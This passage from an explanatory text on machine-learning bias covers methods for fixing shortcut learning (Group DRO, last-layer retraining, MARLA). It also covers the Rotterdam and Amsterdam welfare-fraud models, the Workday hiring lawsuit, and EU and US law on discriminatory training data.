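Some repairs change the data, as when Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with illness as the label. Others change the instructions given with the examples, as inoculation prompting does for language models. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts most repairs for shortcuts by whether they change the training data, the features a model learns or the training procedure.

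The best-known change to the procedure is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Let π_g be subgroup g's share of the data and R_g(f) the average penalty of model f on that subgroup. Ordinary training looks for

min over f of Σ π_g × R_g(f)

while Group DRO looks for

min over f of ( max over g of R_g(f) )

Suppose 95% of pictures show birds on their usual background and the rest show them on an unusual one. One model gets 1% of the usual pictures and 60% of the unusual ones wrong, for an average error of about 4%. Another gets 5% of both kinds wrong. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average error is lower. Group DRO selects the second, whose average error is about one percentage point higher but which makes over 90% fewer errors on unusual pictures.

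In practice, Group DRO gives each subgroup a weight and raises it when the penalty for that subgroup is high. This achieves little if the network has memorised its rare examples, since their penalty is then near zero. Group DRO therefore needs limits on memorising, such as keeping the network's weights small or stopping training early. It also needs a subgroup label for every training example.

On the skewed tissue images, Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst combination from 9.2% to 53.9%. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trade-off on a large collection of chest X-rays. With patients' race as the only known subgroup, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 69.6% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 80.9%.

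### Retraining the last layer

Another repair requires less computation and is based on the assumption that a biased network has learned the right features but gives them too little weight. For example, a network trained on Waterbirds may detect beaks and feathers in its earlier layers, but its last layer may base the answer mostly on the background. Developers freeze the earlier layers and retrain the last one on a small set of examples in which every subgroup is equally common. Ideally, these examples were not used in the original training.

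Gourabathina and colleagues tested a version that used no subgroup labels.

| | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, last layer retrained | Average, ordinary training | Average, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% | 84.1% | 92.2% |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 57.6% | 73.7% | 95.0% | 93.6% |
| Toxic comments | 63.2% | 64.4% | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| Contradictions between sentences | 66.4% | 63.8% | 81.0% | 80.2% |
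| Chest X-rays | 41.7% | 75.8% | 88.6% | 79.1% |

The average rose on Waterbirds because the test pictures mix birds and backgrounds more than the training pictures do. It fell on the other datasets, by as much as 9.5 points on the X-rays. On the two language tasks, the average fell while the worst group improved little or got worse.

### Balancing the data

Builders can balance a dataset by discarding examples from the common subgroups, but this can leave very little data. Delzer and Bender's training sets shrank from 800 images to 32 when they cut every subgroup to the size of the smallest. Repeating the rare examples keeps the rest of the data but adds no information, so a network trained 20 times on each of the 56 waterbirds on land still has only 56 distinct examples of them to learn from.

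Balancing a dataset on the wrong variable can make a model less accurate. When Gourabathina and colleagues balanced only the outcomes in a set of intensive care records, without using subgroup labels, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.6% for the worst-performing group and from 80.0% to 60.9% on average.

New examples help more, and software can sometimes make them. Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses the picture-altering software described earlier. A teacher, normally a human expert, looks at each altered picture that changed the model's answer. If the correct answer hasn't changed, as with the bolder watermark on an unsmiling face, the method adds the picture to the training set with its original label. These pictures contradict the shortcut, and nobody has to identify it beforehand.

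Another possibility is to train the model on the reason for each label as well as the label itself. Tao and Shokri had experts mark the part of each picture that justifies its label, such as the beak when two species differ only in beak size. Training then alternates between matching the labels and making the features of the whole picture resemble those of the marked part. They trained networks on 100 pictures of triangles pointing up or down, then tested them on pentagons cut from triangles. Accuracy was 67.3% with labels alone and 85.5% with the marked regions. An earlier method, which penalises a model for using information outside the marked region, reached 60.5%. These are simple shapes, and the advantage was small or absent in some other tests.

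### Keeping disagreement and declining to answer

More examples can't settle what an ambiguous word or comment means, but builders can train a model on all the annotators' votes instead of just the majority's. If 30% of annotators call a comment toxic, the model learns to give "toxic" a probability of 30%, just as the best program gave each meaning of "PCI" its true share. The website can then send comments like this to a moderator.

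This requires several votes per item, which costs more. The chance that no annotator calls the comment toxic is 34% with three annotators and 3% with ten. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a related idea when they trained scoring models to output a range of scores.

A model can also abstain and pass uncertain cases to a person. In the earlier example of "PCI", two-thirds of the notes came from cardiology, where the best guess was right 95% of the time, and the rest came from departments where it was right 80% of the time. If the program answers only the cardiology notes and a person reads the others correctly, errors fall from 10% of all notes to 3.3%, but someone has to read a third of them. The remaining errors affect every cardiology patient who had the brain treatment, because the program's confidence is high for all of their notes.

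Having a model abstain when its confidence is low works if it is less confident on the inputs it gets wrong. Abstention doesn't help with errors caused by a shortcut or a consistently wrong label, because the model makes those errors with high confidence. It can also fail on unfamiliar material. Larson and Leach report that on documents from other sources, image-only models' ability to identify those outside their categories fell towards chance.

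### Which repairs work best?

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs by applying each to the same biased networks. Three have already been described. The other two first compare a network's internal activity for images with and without a cue to find a direction that represents the cue. One method then removes that direction, and the other penalises the network for responding to it.

The table averages their results over nine datasets. The first column of figures gives all four combinations of label and cue equal weight.

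| Repair | What it needs in advance | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 65% | 22% |
| Retrain the last layer | Subgroup labels for a small balanced set | 69% | 36% |
| Group DRO | Subgroup labels for all examples | 71% | 48% |
| Remove the cue's direction | Examples labelled with and without the cue | 75% | 48% |
| Penalise responses to the cue | Examples labelled with and without the cue | 79% | 61% |
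| Add altered pictures | A teacher who knows the right answers | 84% | 63% |

The ranking overstates the advantage of the winner, counterfactual knowledge distillation (last row). Both researchers have also written papers on this method. Its teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods didn't have. Retraining the last layer had to reuse old training images, which in most cases the network already classified perfectly, so it had almost nothing to learn from them. The datasets were also tiny, and all the networks had the same design.

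Even the best-performing method did not help with one version of the tissue images, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and accuracy for the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. It also required the most computation.

Methods that need labels for the cue depend heavily on the quality of those labels. In microscope images of ovarian follicles, a network had learned to use size instead of the number of cell layers. Penalising responses to size raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% when the researchers used the true labels. When they used labels from grouped heat maps, accuracy was 68.8%, lower than the original 72.5%.

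Other comparisons suggest that no ranking of methods will hold everywhere. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They advise builders to choose a method that does well on the benchmark most like their own problem, which is sensible but requires some idea of what the problem is.

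### Faults that nobody has named

Most of these repairs fix only faults that someone has identified. Gourabathina and colleagues prove a version of this limit for Group DRO. They show that every set of subgroups contains at least one that, if left out, leads to one of two results. Either Group DRO cannot improve on ordinary training for the worst-performing remaining subgroup, or it could choose a solution that is worse for the omitted subgroup than ordinary training.

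For example, suppose one model is wrong for 2% of group A, 30% of group B and 10% of group C, and another is wrong for 8%, 10% and 40%. If the builder knows only about A and B, Group DRO will select the second model because its worst known error rate is 10% instead of 30%, even though its error rate for group C is four times as high.

The proof shows only that this can happen. In a test on toxic comments, the researchers revealed one identity at a time, such as Black or Muslim, and measured accuracy for the identity with the lowest score. Group DRO raised that accuracy from 48.0% to between 62.9% and 66.7%, so protecting one group seems to have helped others. Average accuracy fell by about three points.

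Some methods look for faults without a list. SURF needs a description of the failure but not of its cause, and SPELUNKA needs neither. Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, called MARLA, repairs a model as well. It runs the model on examples held back from its training and gives each one a weight proportional to

exp( γ × (1 − p) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to the recorded label and γ controls how strongly the method favours likely mistakes. It then finds the few directions in the model's internal activity along which the heavily weighted examples differ most, and learns a small correction to the output along those directions only.

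MARLA used no subgroup labels and had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. In classifying celebrities' hair colour, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 82.8% and left average accuracy almost unchanged. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell by nine points. MARLA's inventors ran these tests themselves. The method can only reweight features that the model has already learned.

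MARLA also assumes the recorded labels are correct. An example can have a low p because the model fits cases of that kind poorly or because the label is wrong, and the method gives the example extra weight either way. If clerks had rejected every applicant with a foreign diploma, the model's predictions would match all those labels, and the method would have no errors to work from. To find that fault, the school would need someone to grade the files again without seeing where the diplomas came from.

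## What do these errors mean for decisions about people?

The school and its clerks are invented, but the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a real model with several of the same faults. From 2017 to 2021, the city gave each of its about 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score and investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores each year. Some investigations only checked documents such as bank statements. In others, officials visited people at home and reportedly went through their laundry and counted their toothbrushes. Small errors led to large repayment demands or to benefits being cut or stopped.

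Lighthouse Reports, an organisation of investigative journalists, spent almost two years trying to get the system's files. Rotterdam handed over the model and its code. It refused to share the training data but accidentally included them in a file of charts. This work led to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), written with the magazine WIRED. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain the tests behind it in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

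### Who was in Rotterdam's training data

The model learned from 12,707 people whom Rotterdam had already investigated. About half of them were labeled "fraud", but when the city investigated people at random, only about 21% had broken a rule. Many of the other investigations started with an anonymous tip or a check on one group, such as all the men in a certain postcode.

Mixing these sources can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 20% of both men and women break the rules. The city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds 200 violations. It investigates 1,000 women after tips, half of which are correct, and finds 500. A model trained on these cases will rate women as 2.5 times as risky as men, and held-back cases from the same archive will show the same difference. Braun and colleagues could not establish which groups this affected, because Rotterdam would not reveal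 how it had chosen each person.

The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. If half of those 52 had broken a rule, the true rate among similar young people could plausibly be between 36% and 64%. The model still scored young people. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains that a fitted function returns an answer even where it had few examples to learn from.

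Age had by far the largest influence on the score, and younger people scored higher. The shortage of examples of younger people can't fully explain this, since scores also fell with age among older people, who were much better represented.

The label was also a poor proxy because, like the British benefit label described earlier, it put deliberate fraud and honest mistakes in one category. Rotterdam itself said many violations came from a duty to immediately report small changes in income or living situation, through a process many recipients don't understand. Someone who struggles with Dutch is more likely to get the paperwork wrong, so a model could learn to treat poor Dutch as a sign of dishonesty.

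### What the caseworkers' notes became

The model used 315 features, of which 54 recorded caseworkers' personal judgements. Caseworkers could also write general comments, but the system stored any comment as 1 and an empty field as 0. "Shows desire to achieve results" and "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model would use their notes.

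An empty field could also affect the score. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have a comment about their attitude, and in one profile that Braun and colleagues tested, the missing comment raised the score slightly. Perhaps caseworkers write less about people they find hard to talk to, in which case the empty field was partly another measure of how well someone spoke Dutch.

Another feature used numerical codes for 265 languages. About half of the people had the code 0, and the city could not explain what it meant. People with that code were over-represented among those with high scores.

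To measure the effect of a feature, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the data, changed that feature for everyone in each copy, and compared the scores. The model flagged 2.2 times as many people when they recorded everyone as having poor Dutch as when they recorded everyone as fluent. It flagged a profile of a migrant mother more than five times as often as one of a single Dutch man. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7, but changing only whether people had a child gave a factor of 1.09, so most of the difference came from other features.

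These tests show whom the model flagged but not whether it was wrong about them. Rotterdam withheld the fraud labels, so nobody outside the city could check whether the groups with high scores had broken the rules more often. The city's evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. With 21% of recipients having broken some rule, that would mean about 32 violations for every 100 people flagged, and 68 investigations that found nothing.

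Rotterdam wrote code to check for over-represented groups but never ran it. The city did run similar tests, found that some groups were over-represented, and changed the features four times. In 2021, a city councillor still insisted there was no bias in the algorithm's input or output. The city paused the system that year, after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, as the Pulitzer Center also reports. Some later accounts wrongly credit the 2023 investigation with stopping the system.

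van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that scrutiny of the system's categories could have identified such biases before launch. That is true of the comment field and the unexplained zero, which anyone could have questioned without running the model. It would not have been enough to reveal the effect of tips, which requires a record of how each investigation began.

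### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam knew about such failures when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model was to replace the caseworkers who decide which new benefit applications go to investigators. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Amsterdam's precautions. The city chose a readable model of the type Caruana and colleagues had used for pneumonia. It limited the model to 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and number of recorded addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It also consulted its data protection officer and Deloitte, and tested for bias.

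The city also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents benefit recipients. The council's objections led the city to drop age and several other features. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The training data for Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label depended partly on personal interpretation.

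In 2022 the city ran the model on past applications and had investigators check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows four ways to compare the model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who merited no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
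| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last looks worse for Dutch ones. The measures are connected:

share wrongly flagged among those who merited no investigation = (share flagged × share of flags that were wrong) / share who merited no investigation

The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others merited no investigation. Even if the city had flagged both groups equally often and been wrong about equal shares of those flagged, it would have wrongly flagged a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants who merited no investigation, because the same number would be divided by 40% instead of 53%. All three measures can be equal only if the model never flags anyone wrongly.

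A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so the formula doesn't imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing one gap always widens another.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged across groups, because an unfounded investigation does harm. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women.

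### The bias that came back reversed

To correct the gap between nationalities, the city reweighted the training data, so that some cases counted for more than others. In the standard version of this method, each case has the weight

(number expected if group and label were unrelated) / (actual number)

Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled as worth investigating. If nationality and label were unrelated, each group would have 50 applicants with that label. Each Western applicant with the label is therefore counted as 50/40 = 1.25 cases, and each non-Western one as 50/60 = 0.83. For applicants without the label, the weights are swapped, with 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones. This removes the link between nationality and label from the training data, which is right if the link came from biased investigations but not if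 it reflected a real difference.

The method worked on the earlier applications. The model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and an internal test suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a live pilot in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had but was no better at finding applications with problems. It was now also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

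Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because violations were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people, but nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

Chance may be part of the reason. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time.

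Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, but the official responsible for social affairs stopped the project in November 2023, and applications went back to the caseworkers. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Screening job applicants

Hiring systems have had the same problem for longer. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a tool trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon stopped the tool from reacting to such words but could not be sure that it wouldn't respond to other signs of gender.

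A general language model can rank CVs without being trained on one employer's past hiring choices, but employers who use such models may make the same mistakes. In a job market simulated by Kim and colleagues, these shared mistakes left many more applicants without any interview than independent random choices would have.

The main court case about automated hiring in the United States is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was turned down every time. He sued in February 2023. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing staff and so reproduces their biases, which the company disputes. They also argue that a CV can reveal race indirectly, as Mobley's does by listing Morehouse College, a historically Black institution.

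Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance of success, only about one applicant in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. If the chance were 2%, 13% of applicants would be. A long run of rejections is therefore a reason to look for a fault, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

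Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let most of the case continue on the theory of unintentional discrimination, according to Dorrian's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a single age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring their claims on behalf of much larger groups of applicants.

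Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and also asked the judge to break up the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions and configure the tools, and that there is no evidence its AI features assessed most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

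That comparison is weak evidence either way, because most applications fail even when no software ranks them. A better test would compare the success rates of similar older and younger applicants, with and without the features. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Workday says this is because the data it had to disclose did not include ages. Without ages, nobody can measure a difference between the groups. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

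### When ordinary behaviour looks hostile

In war, acting on a false alarm can kill someone. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines this risk. One of its examples is a system that identifies buildings protected by the laws of war. If its developers treat Western architecture, such as that of churches, as typical of all civilian buildings, the system may fail to recognise protected buildings elsewhere.

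Behaviour can mislead a system in the same way. Blanchard and Bruun cite older research on the practice of assuming that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. A model trained on such judgements could learn the assumption as a rule.

Suppose a system watches 10,000 men, ten of whom are fighters, and treats travelling in a group at night as a sign of hostility. Nine of the fighters do this, but so do 5% of the other men, who may be farmers going to irrigate their fields. The system flags nine fighters and about 500 civilians, so more than 98% of its alarms are false. The same farmers will trigger it every night. If soldiers then record everyone they attack as a fighter, these errors will appear as successes in the next training set.

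### The same people each time

Scattered errors also harm people, but they spread the harm differently. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, and everyone applies to all ten.

| | Independent errors | The same error everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong rejections per applicant | 1 | 1 |
| Applicants wrongly rejected at least once | 65% | 10% |
| Applicants wrongly rejected by all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

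Almost every applicant eventually gets a fair assessment if employers' errors are independent, but a tenth never get one if the employers share an error, even though each employer is equally accurate in both cases. Waiting doesn't help those applicants much either if the model stays the same. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, but about 70% of the features in its 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 models were the same.

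A consistent error also works like a policy. If Rotterdam's council had proposed investigating people with poor Dutch at twice the usual rate, residents could have opposed the plan before it took effect, but the model did much the same thing without a vote. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* warns employers that American judges may treat a screening tool as a "unified policy" even when different employers use it differently.

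### Are human deciders better?

Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of Smart Check more often wrongly flagged men and people of other nationalities. Replacing the caseworkers with the model would therefore have changed which groups were most affected by mistakes. The existing process was not very accurate, since more than half of the investigations of applications had found no wrongdoing.

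In the pilot, the model did no better than the caseworkers. Accounts differ on how directly the city could compare the two. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the old process. The results come from one city and one model, so they don't show whether people or models are fairer in general.

The best argument for models is that people can test them. An auditor can run the same file twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and repeat this for every file in the archive. This test works less well on caseworkers, because the same caseworker would remember the first version and a different one might have different habits. Amsterdam measured the model's bias, adjusted the training data and measured again within about a year. It made no systematic attempt to correct the caseworkers' bias, and it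 has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the subject.

But finding a bias doesn't guarantee that anyone will remove it. Rotterdam kept using its model after its own tests found that some groups were over-represented, and Amsterdam's correction didn't last. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that balancing nationalities might still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. He also questioned whether a city should judge people by such predictions at all, and suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied.

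People who receive benefits tend to share his doubts. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a right of appeal increased recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition to it. Their concern is reasonable if the reviewer sees the score before deciding the appeal, because reviewers often follow biased advice.

### European law on training data

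The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats many systems used in hiring and in decisions about public benefits as high-risk. It excludes systems used only for military purposes. Article 10 sets rules for the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems, and several of these rules concern faults described earlier.

Developers must document where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned them, and what they assume the data measure. They must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and take steps to correct both. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where the system will operate. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive data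 such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which they often cannot do without such data.

Organisations that use high-risk systems have their own duties under the Act, such as assigning competent people to oversee the systems. Public bodies must generally also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Amendments have changed the timetable, so the current consolidated text of the Act is a more reliable source for the dates than older guides.

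Article 10 doesn't specify how to measure bias in data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (July 2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues propose a "data bias profile" to help with this. It is a set of measurements for three faults: too few examples of a disadvantaged group, labels skewed against that group, and features that reveal who belongs to it.

To find out which of these matter most, the researchers added faults to the training data of seven datasets, including COMPAS and two collections of medical images. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's examples, or changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable. They also varied how well the other features predicted group membership, and left the test data unaltered.

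Missing examples led to less discrimination than researchers in the field had generally assumed. Skewed labels did more harm, particularly when combined with revealing features. This makes sense because a model trained on one group can still work for another if the same rule holds for both, but a model trained on skewed labels learns a different rule for each. Even a representative dataset can therefore produce a discriminatory model.

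The study treats the original labels as correct, which is doubtful for COMPAS, where re-arrest is used as a proxy for crime. The researchers designed their measurements to work without outside information, so the measurements can show that labels differ between groups, but not how much of the difference is real. Ceccon and colleagues present the profile as a proof of concept, not as a way to establish compliance.

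### American law on unintended discrimination

American employment law bans "disparate impact" as well as intentional discrimination. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, applicants can challenge a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes people by race, sex or another protected trait. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicants can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful practice that does less harm. Using a better label or a less biased model could be such a practice.

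In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not repeal Title VII, so private lawsuits can continue. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, expected federal agencies to bring few or no new cases, but individuals and state agencies to bring more.

The law is less settled for age. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view, as HR Dive reports. The California district court hearing the Workday case decided the opposite in a 2017 case, and the age claim was still before it in November 2026. In June 2026 the judge also let the plaintiffs continue with claims under California law, because Workday is headquartered there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

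States and cities have added their own rules. Since July 2023, New York City has required a bias audit before employers use certain automated hiring tools. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Mills also reports that since 1 October 2026, Connecticut law has stopped employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

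### Questions for an organisation that uses a model

An employer or a city often buys its model, so the seller may know how the data were collected while the buyer knows how the decisions affect people. The buyer needs answers to the questions below before using the model, and can make those answers a condition of the contract.

| Question | Fault it could reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the training data, and how did they get there? | A skewed sample | Rotterdam's mixture of tips, targeted checks and random checks |
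| What does the label record, and how does that differ from what we want to know? | A proxy label | The health score that predicted cost instead of illness |
| Did earlier decisions affect the features or outcomes? | Data shaped by past decisions | The sepsis alarm that used antibiotic orders |
| What does each code, zero and blank mean? | Ambiguous records | Rotterdam's language code 0 |
| Does the model still work at another site, or when we remove a suspicious cue? | A shortcut | X-ray models that recognised the hospital |
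| Would an equally accurate model treat this person differently? | An underspecified dataset | Conflicting predictions of re-arrest |
| Who is wrongly flagged or rejected, and by which measure? | Subgroup errors hidden by an average | Smart Check's opposite results on different measures |
| What can reviewers see besides the score, and how often do they overrule it? | Review that repeats the model's error | Volunteers who adopted an AI's mistake |
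| Do other organisations that assess the same people use this model? | Errors shared between institutions | Applicants rejected by every firm |
| How accurate and fair is the process we want to replace? | No basis for comparison | Amsterdam's caseworkers, whose bias the city measured only while building Smart Check |
| What result would make us stop? | A known error that stays in use | Rotterdam's repeated changes to a model it had already found to be biased |
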